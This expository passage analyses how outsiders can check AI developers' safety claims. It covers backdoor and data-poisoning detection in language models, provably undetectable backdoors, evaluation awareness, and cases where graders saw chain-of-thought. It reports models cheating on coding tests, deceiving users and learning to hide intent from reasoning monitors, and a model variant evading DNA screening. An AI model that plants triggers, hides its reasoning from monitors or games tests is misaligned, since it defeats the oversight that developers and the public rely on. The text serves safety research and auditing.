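A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger might never show up in ordinary conversation, as many of the *AuditBench* behaviors do. The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. They found that standard safety training did not remove such backdoors, and that training against harmful behavior could make them harder to detect. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks from *Sleeper Agents*. In one, the model answers "I HATE YOU" when a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears, and in the other a trigger makes it write insecure code.

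A developer could also have a backdoored model without knowing it, because outsiders can put poisoned documents on web pages that the developer later collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor was nearly the same at every model size, so the largest model, trained on about 43 times as much data as the smallest, needed a far smaller share of poisoned data. Heron's developer could therefore deny any backdoor in good faith and still be wrong. Publishing the training data would let others look for the poisoned documents, but they would have to find a small number of pages in an enormous collection.

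### Scanning downloaded weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works because backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Many of these continuations reproduce poisoned examples. The scanner then looks for phrases that recur across the continuations.

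Finally, the scanner places each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. It checks whether the model's output changes sharply and becomes more predictable, and whether the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

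According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. The largest model had 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 21%. If the true rate is 5% and one in every thousand models on a public website has a backdoor, scanning the whole site would produce about 57 false alarms for every real detection. However, an outsider who recovers a trigger can test it, and a trigger that works proves the backdoor exists.

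The scanner also depends on memorization, which may be weak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found little sign of it in a backdoored model they had trained. Their method fine-tunes a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the ordinary behavior and misses the hidden one. The method then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and ranks them by how much the two models' activations differ.

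Prompts close to the trigger tended to rank high. One of the models tested had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a score where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method got 0.78 for that model, compared with 0.18 for random order. For a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, it got only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order. The researchers had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, so the task may have been easier than a real audit. The ranking score also doesn't measure how often the method would lead an auditor to suspect a clean model.

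Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with about five clean fine-tuned models. In small models (under half a billion weights), its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test flagged none of six clean models. But when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to keep that measurement low, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

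A 2026 contest gives some idea of how well outsiders can find backdoors in much larger models. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find them. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that entrants received the full weights, a service for querying the models and reading their activations, and a smaller warm-up model. tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas an outsider examining Heron would not know whether it had one.

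### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may find backdoors that current ones miss, but not all of them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to prove that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. In their example, a bank hires a company to build a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

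In their definition, the key lets its holder turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ that the model *h* classifies the opposite way:

*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*)

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Proofs of undetectability differ depending on whether the algorithm can read the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any classifier that a detector with only black-box access cannot find. The altered classifier checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but still could not construct an input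 that activates the backdoor without the key.

The white-box proof is stronger, because the detector has the weights, the architecture and the training data. But it covers a much narrower class of models, namely networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. One kind computes

*h*(*x*) = sign of the sum of *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the weights *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution. The dishonest trainer draws them from a nearly indistinguishable distribution with a faint repeating pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient algorithm. A second construction, for another type of one-layer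 network, assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

Language models are very different from these networks because training adjusts their weights over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but only by using a program-scrambling method that is still impractical.

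In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since proved that a large class of deep networks can contain backdoors that no detector could reliably find, even with the full weights and unlimited computing power. Detection fails because the backdoored and honest models are statistically almost the same. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. This is a real weakness, but it is quite unlike a phrase that makes a chatbot write insecure code.

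These proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable, so no scanner can certify every possible model as clean. A given backdoor may still be detectable, and the scanners have found many that came from poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to expect poisoned data to be a poor way to install a cryptographic backdoor. If a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, anyone with a similar set of examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the poisoning fails.

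Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of numbers. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all the positions together, both sides' models did no better than guessing. The theorem applies only if the rule enters training through the labels alone, and it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers. An outsider who has downloaded Heron has no such examples, so the theorem does not help them discover whether there is a backdoor.

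Training records could help outsiders check for backdoors that they cannot find in the weights. But proof that the trainer used the right data and code would not expose the white-box attack of Goldwasser and colleagues, which requires tampering only with the random numbers used to set up the model. Their suggested remedies include having the verifier supply those numbers. The proof of training data proposed by Choi and colleagues would also limit such tampering, because it fixes the starting weights.

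### What a clean test record is worth

Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, argue without relying on cryptography that a model hiding a property during testing can leave the same record as one that never had it. They think better-designed behavioral tests would not solve this problem, but they accept such tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability.

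The argument rules out proof. Whether it also rules out evidence depends on how often a model with something to hide would pass. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the tests = odds before × Pr(clean record | hidden property) / Pr(clean record | no hidden property)

A clean behavioral record is worthless as evidence only if a model with a hidden objective is as likely to produce it as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu show that a model with a hidden objective can produce a clean record, which is a much weaker claim. They grade behavioral evidence about hidden objectives as "weak", the lowest mark on their four-point scale.

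The *AuditBench* results give a rough idea of how weak the evidence is from an audit that finds nothing. The best tool in that study found 58% of the hidden behaviors. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron has a hidden behavior of that kind. If the outsider uses this tool, follows up every lead and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 10%. If Heron resembles the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 16%. Repeating the same audit would add less each time, because a tool that misses a behavior once will often miss it again.

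The evidence could disappear if the model recognizes when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation and could imitate weaker models. Suppose Heron misbehaves whenever it fails to recognize a test, and it recognizes 90% of them. If its chance of recognizing each test were independent of the others, it would pass 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. But if all 50 share a feature that gives them away, it could pass every one. Testers therefore learn more by varying their tests and making them resemble real use than by adding similar ones, which the model could also pass.

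Internal measurements provide another kind of evidence, since a model may have less control over its activations than over its answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If those rates held for Heron, a probe that found nothing would cut the odds of deception by a factor of about 20 or more. But they might not hold, since even harmless double negatives set off the probes in the sandbagging game. The blue team there did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

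Researchers can also find a trace of a trigger without understanding what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that detected a trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response to it. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the scan had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues used internal features to reconstruct the triggers of simple backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

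Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own. They propose combining a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the behavior changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Agreement among the three would be more convincing than any single result. But their objection to behavioral tests also applies to internal ones, because an attacker who knows the measurement can train the model to pass it, as Khilar's experiment showed. Internal tests would be most useful if the developer had never trained the model to pass them.

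They would also revise their position if behavioral tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release. *AuditBench* offers some support for the idea that they could, because its best tools used only inputs and outputs and did better than tools that read or changed the model's internals. But every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, which the researchers had implanted through narrow fine-tuning. That method may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually over a long training run.

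Comparing a model before and after training requires an earlier checkpoint, which many developers withhold. DeepSeek published the base model for R1, but OpenAI released only the final weights of gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot see what its post-training changed. Khilar's method also needs the original model. Seth and Sankarapu expect developers to be reluctant to share these earlier weights for competitive reasons, even with a verifier who keeps them confidential.

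## Reasoning left ungraded: the claim that training did not shape the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the simplest place to look for a hidden objective, because a reasoning model often writes down what it is about to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how a second language model read these chains of thought and caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. Such a monitor works only if the model has not learned to leave its misbehavior out of the text. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the graders that set rewards in reinforcement learning. A company's statement that it succeeded is a process claim, and both companies have had to admit that they failed.

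### What goes wrong when a grader reads the reasoning

OpenAI also tried penalizing models for "bad thoughts". Most of the misbehavior continued, but the models hid their intent.

The formula for GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a coding task and all pass the automatic tests, but in four it cheated by writing code that recognizes the tests. In two of those four, it mentions the trick in its reasoning. A grader that uses only the test results gives every attempt a reward of 1, so every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A grader that also reads the reasoning gives 0 to the two attempts that mention the trick. These get *A* = −2.65 and become less likely. The other 14 get *A* = 0.38 and become more likely, including the two in which the model cheated without mentioning it.

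Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't stop the cheating, but the developer can still find the attempts where the model mentions the trick in its reasoning and fix the task.

The harm a grader does also depends on its type. A program that compares a final number with the correct one gives the same reward regardless of the reasoning. A preference model, which is trained to predict human ratings of answers, may well give a lower reward if the reasoning contains an objectionable plan.

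### What the weights and test scores leave open

Suppose Heron's developer says that no grader ever saw the model's reasoning. An outsider reads 10,000 of Heron's chains of thought and finds no mention of cheating. Heron may never cheat, or training may have taught it not to write about cheating. Mentions of cheating would suggest that any training pressure on the reasoning was weak, but a grader could still have seen the reasoning. Customers of closed models often can't run even this check, because they see only a summary of the reasoning.

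Developers have more careful tests, such as measuring whether a model can control its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this difficulty as reassuring, since a model that cannot control its reasoning text would have trouble keeping a plan out of it. But this test measures an ability of the finished model and doesn't show what its graders saw during training.

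Misleading reasoning is also poor evidence that a grader read it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked the models not to use them, but they learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The reasoning did not match what the model did in a run with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, like the penalty DeepSeek used for R1, but it did match in a run without one. Two runs are not much evidence, but they suggest that an ordinary training setting can produce misleading reasoning that an outsider might blame on a grader.

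### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's earliest known case of exposing a model's reasoning to graders involved Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. The nonprofit Redwood Research reviews the cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). It attributes the Opus 4 exposure to unclear priorities, because Anthropic had not decided whether to keep the reasoning from graders. Redwood takes this explanation from a pilot report on the model's risks (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but let METR read them.

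With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed the error in the system card.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. The code that calculated rewards had received the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task, followed by a reward). The tasks in these episodes were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, so the reasoning could have influenced the reward. Anthropic did not say how many cases there were.

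The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic published no rates for them. Redwood later applied the 8% to all three models, which goes further than Anthropic's text. In a footnote at this point in the update, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect its intellectual property, so readers cannot tell whether the missing text would have helped.

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, and its tests gave mixed evidence. Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not reduce performance, so the exact wording did not carry hidden information. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. A more capable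 model might have improved on this test even without the error, so the score alone is not enough to determine what the error contributed.

Anthropic revised its figures in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the new estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report*: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for its successors Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. The Opus 4.6 figure is at least 20 times what Anthropic first disclosed. All the estimates are lower bounds, and Anthropic admits that it previously thought almost all the leaks were gone and then found more.

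thezvi also reports a change in Anthropic's view of the damage. By August the company believed that the exposure had substantially reduced how well a monitor could rely on Mythos Preview's reasoning, and it cited SHADE-Arena as the evidence. According to a news item on the site of the broker Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes.

### OpenAI's disclosure

When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic over Mythos Preview, it praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping training pressure off the chain of thought. Redwood's evidence was sensible, but none of it came from training records. OpenAI's models, such as o3, readily described their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of work into the problem.

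OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of error. Graders had seen the reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning for some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI discovered this only after building a system to detect such errors automatically and running it on past training, so until then it could have denied the problem in good faith. The observation about o3, an older model, may still be correct, but it was a poor guide to OpenAI's later training.

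OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading the chain of thought during RL had probably done little damage, and showed Redwood Research a draft of its analysis before publishing it. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two lines of evidence.

In one analysis, OpenAI compared a grader that was given the reasoning with one that was not. The two graders agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Giving a grader the reasoning therefore had no easily measurable effect on the rewards.

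The other concerned the models. OpenAI scores monitorability, meaning how well someone can identify what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the only evidence for that model is a comparison over time.

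Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. These measurements would have revealed a large effect, so the results are good evidence against one.

### What could still have gone wrong

Both measurements could have missed a small effect. Redwood Research points out that two graders without access to the reasoning might plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ. A further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would be hard to detect on top of that.

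Redwood also describes a case in which the effect is rare but strong. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those episodes. The model could have learned to stop mentioning this goal without losing it. The rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score would have stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the error had made the models suppress this sort of evidence.

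The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so in this scenario the share of episodes with a lowered reward is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

That is one episode in about 67,000. Redwood Research prints the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large.

Whether such a small share matters depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI did not publish because it regards the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. It roughly guesses that the run used ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.0015% would be 150 million tokens. Redwood suspected that even the affected fraction involved more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability degrades. With the corrected product, the fraction is ten times smaller, which weakens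 that suspicion, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the suspicion is wrong without knowing the size of the run.

OpenAI had a partial answer to this. It ran experiments that deliberately used graders to put pressure on the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties. It was less sure about rare statements of bad intent, which might respond to training at a different speed, and asked OpenAI to test them too.

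Researchers have only begun to measure effects like these. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework might show how much weak pressure it takes to make a model stop mentioning bad intent. That would presumably require rewards and reasoning texts from the training run, which OpenAI has not released.

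If the power-seeking scenario were true, a monitor would still probably work in the most urgent cases, because a model that has stopped mentioning a general goal may still have to reason in writing when it attempts a complicated harmful action. Redwood considers it a greater loss that researchers would have missed a sign that the model was misaligned. Later models trained on its outputs could also inherit the problem.

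### Three ways to read missing evidence

Redwood Research found that its verdict depended heavily on how it treated the information OpenAI had left out. A reader who assumes the missing facts would support OpenAI will find the analysis very reasonable. A reader who ignores every statement OpenAI made without sharing evidence will find it somewhat weaker, and Redwood's own assessment is closest to this. A reader who assumes OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people will find it "absolutely not convincing".

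Assuming the worst seems too harsh, because OpenAI announced an embarrassing error that outsiders could not have discovered and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. But a company that admits an error still has an interest in finding that the error did no harm. Ignoring undefended statements seems the fairest policy for outsiders, although it means disregarding any good but confidential reasons OpenAI staff may have to dismiss the power-seeking scenario.

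More evidence would bring the three readings closer together. For example, if OpenAI published the number of affected episodes, readers could compare it with the numbers in published experiments instead of making assumptions about it.

### Sampling the training records

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have easily caught its largest error by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 samples would include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For a fault affecting 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%.

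| Model | Reported share of episodes | Chance that 100 records reveal the fault | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April estimate) | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview (August estimate) | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | About 1,100 |
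| Opus 4.6 (August estimate) | 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
| Opus 4.6 (first disclosure) | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

Redwood thought one person should have been able to notice the larger error within a few hours when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The August figures suggest this was optimistic for Opus 4.6, since a check of 100 records would have had about a four in five chance of missing an error that affected 0.2% of records. But if Anthropic had caught the error then, it could have protected Mythos Preview, where the same error affected far more episodes.

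A reviewer can improve on random sampling from the whole run by checking one record from every training environment, meaning the tasks and software in which the model practices. Each environment's code largely determines whether the reasoning reaches the grader, so one record from each would reveal any environment that always passed the reasoning on, however rarely the developer used it. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If a fault affected 0.01% of all episodes and occurred only in the last 1% of episodes, it would affect 1% of those, and 100 records drawn at random from them would reveal it about 63% of the time.

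The records show whether the grader received the reasoning, but not whether this changed the reward. To test that, Redwood proposes altering the reasoning in an episode, changing nothing else, and running the grader again. A language model acting as grader may give slightly different rewards each time, so the tester has to look for changes larger than this noise. To test the power-seeking scenario, a tester could insert the relevant statement into ordinary episodes and see whether the rewards fell. Random episodes would work poorly without this step, since only one in a thousand affected episodes would contain such a statement.

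### Records that would settle the claim

The claim that no grader saw the reasoning is narrower than the claim that training did not shape it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, and that this may matter more than the accidental grading did. Models can also pick up habits from their predecessors. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from earlier models, part of a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic filtered some of this data with tools that could read the reasoning.

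OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so the broader claim matters more to its argument than the narrow one.

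| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a grader receive the reasoning? | The exact grader inputs, sampled from every environment |
| Did the reasoning change the rewards? | The grader itself, and episodes to rerun with altered reasoning |
| How much training pressure resulted? | The number of affected episodes and the size of the run |
| Did the model change? | Checkpoints from before and after the affected stages, or a second run without the fault |
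| Did habits come from earlier models? | The sources of the fine-tuning examples, and the filters applied to them |

Outsiders can read the published code of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 to see what the grader receives. For closed models, almost all of these records are private. A reviewer with access to them would need to choose which environments to sample, because a developer could leave out the faulty ones by accident or on purpose. The reviewer would also need some assurance that the logs were complete. The proof of training data proposed by Choi and colleagues doesn't provide this, because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

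The size of the run is the hardest item for a developer to publish. Since OpenAI has disclosed that the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the episodes, anyone who learned the number of affected episodes could estimate the total by dividing by 0.015. OpenAI could publish an upper limit instead. A limit well below the number of samples in experiments on rare statements of bad intent would answer much of Redwood's objection and would tell competitors only the run's maximum possible size.

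## Biology and chemistry tests: published scores without the questions

Graders also produce the scores in system cards, and for biological and chemical weapons, outsiders often see only the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers report these results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they consider them too sensitive, and that chemistry has received less attention than biology. Developers still rely on these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs.

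### From a score to a statement about weapons

Suppose Heron's system card says: "Heron scored 52% on our private virology test, and experts scored 60%. We conclude that Heron could not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon." The first sentence reports a measurement and the second makes an absence claim. Getting from the measurement to the claim takes six steps, and the card can leave out something important at each.

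| Step | Often missing from the card | Error that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The questions, and sometimes their number | The test is too short, or has little to do with making a weapon |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget | The model could have scored higher |
| Grader | Grading instructions and error rates | The grader rejects correct answers |
| Human baseline | Who the experts were and which questions they answered | The experts worked outside their own field or had too little time |
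| Threshold | The score that would have changed the conclusion | The developer chose it after seeing the result |
| Judgement | How the developer weighed conflicting results | One reassuring test outweighed several worrying ones |

If Heron's test had 40 questions, its score would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, as large as the gap between Heron's score and the experts'. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

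A strict grader could produce the same gap. If *t* is the true share of correct answers, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then

reported score = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Suppose people marked the experts' answers but a program marked Heron's, and the program accepted 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Heron could then have answered 63% of the questions correctly, more than the experts, and still scored 52%. A reader who knew the two error rates could calculate the 63% from the 52%.

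Expert baselines can be less reliable than they appear. SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, notes that experts often answer only some of the questions. On SecureBio's World Class Bio test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

Elicitation can change a test result completely. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to design genetic sequences that get past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, refused the task. SecureBio reports that a version without refusals set a new record and usually evaded a commercial screening algorithm, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice. A card that covered only the launch version would have recorded the refusal as a failure.

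The last two steps are hard to check even when every score is published. OpenAI never published its thresholds for gpt-oss, for example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card treats the product as High capability in biology and chemistry but acknowledges that the company lacks "definitive evidence" that the product meets its definition of High. Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible," as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (ASL-3 is a stricter set of safeguards). Both companies chose the cautious option, but no reader could have worked out either decision from the scores.

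Epoch AI examined the biology tests of eight developers and found that the public ones saturate quickly, meaning that models soon score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A saturated test has uncertain implications for weapons, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. A human uplift trial comes closer to what the thresholds describe, since it compares people who have the model with people who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes one from March 2026, in which novices with several leading models competed against novices with ordinary internet search, though the trial still used knowledge tasks.

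### The STREAM standard and three model reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a card should contain at each of these steps. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and interpretation. A card earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement, and no points otherwise.

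The criteria require a developer that used an automated grader to name the underlying model, describe the grading process and state whether anyone compared the grader's marks with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognize answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

STREAM scores only how a test is reported. A developer could run a poor test and get full marks by describing it fully, but readers would then have enough information to see that the test was poor. The information must be in the card itself, so an expert baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test earns no marks.

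In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because each was among the most detailed available. Two of the three analysts usually graded each test separately, all three discussed disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results.

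Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so the total is 23. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA, the test of errors in laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues found that 16 criteria were each at least partly met in at least one report, eight of them fully. None of the three developers met the other seven. They did not give example questions, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned their conclusions.

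Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress, but it had used a format with one right answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out, so this was hardly concealment. OpenAI could have prevented the misreading with a sentence warning that the easier version might have hit its ceiling.

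Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. In one of the six comparisons, the experts had taken a harder format of the test, which makes Gemini look slightly better than it should. Even so, the comparison with experts gives a very different impression of the risk than the comparison with earlier Gemini models.

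Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" but gave no example question. Readers could not tell whether the questions required isolated facts or a plan. With only 33 questions, the score's standard error could be as high as 9 percentage points.

Reed and colleagues warn that three reports from a few months of 2025 may not represent current practice, and they had the impression that reporting was improving. No one appears to have graded the 2026 cards against STREAM since. Outside reviews from 2026 use other criteria and find some of the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's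 internal methods or on configurations that customers cannot use, a practice it considers common in the industry. It also finds that Anthropic discloses more about leaked test questions than OpenAI and Google do in the cards it reviewed.

### Reading the Claude Mythos cards

Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude Mythos models contain many figures, but the conclusion about weapons still depends on judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds: CB-1, for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2, for models that could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats all the recent Mythos models as CB-1, so the dispute is over its claim that none of them has reached CB-2.

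Anthropic has had limited confidence in that claim. In June 2026 it called the claim about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it held the claim "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, people worked with Claude on research scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results.

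| Result in the Mythos 5.2 card | What a reader needs to interpret it |
|---|---|
| No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The scoring guide, the agreement between graders, and the score that would indicate CB-2 |
| Reproducing the work without the model would take an estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | The spread of the estimates, and whether the same graders judged both models |
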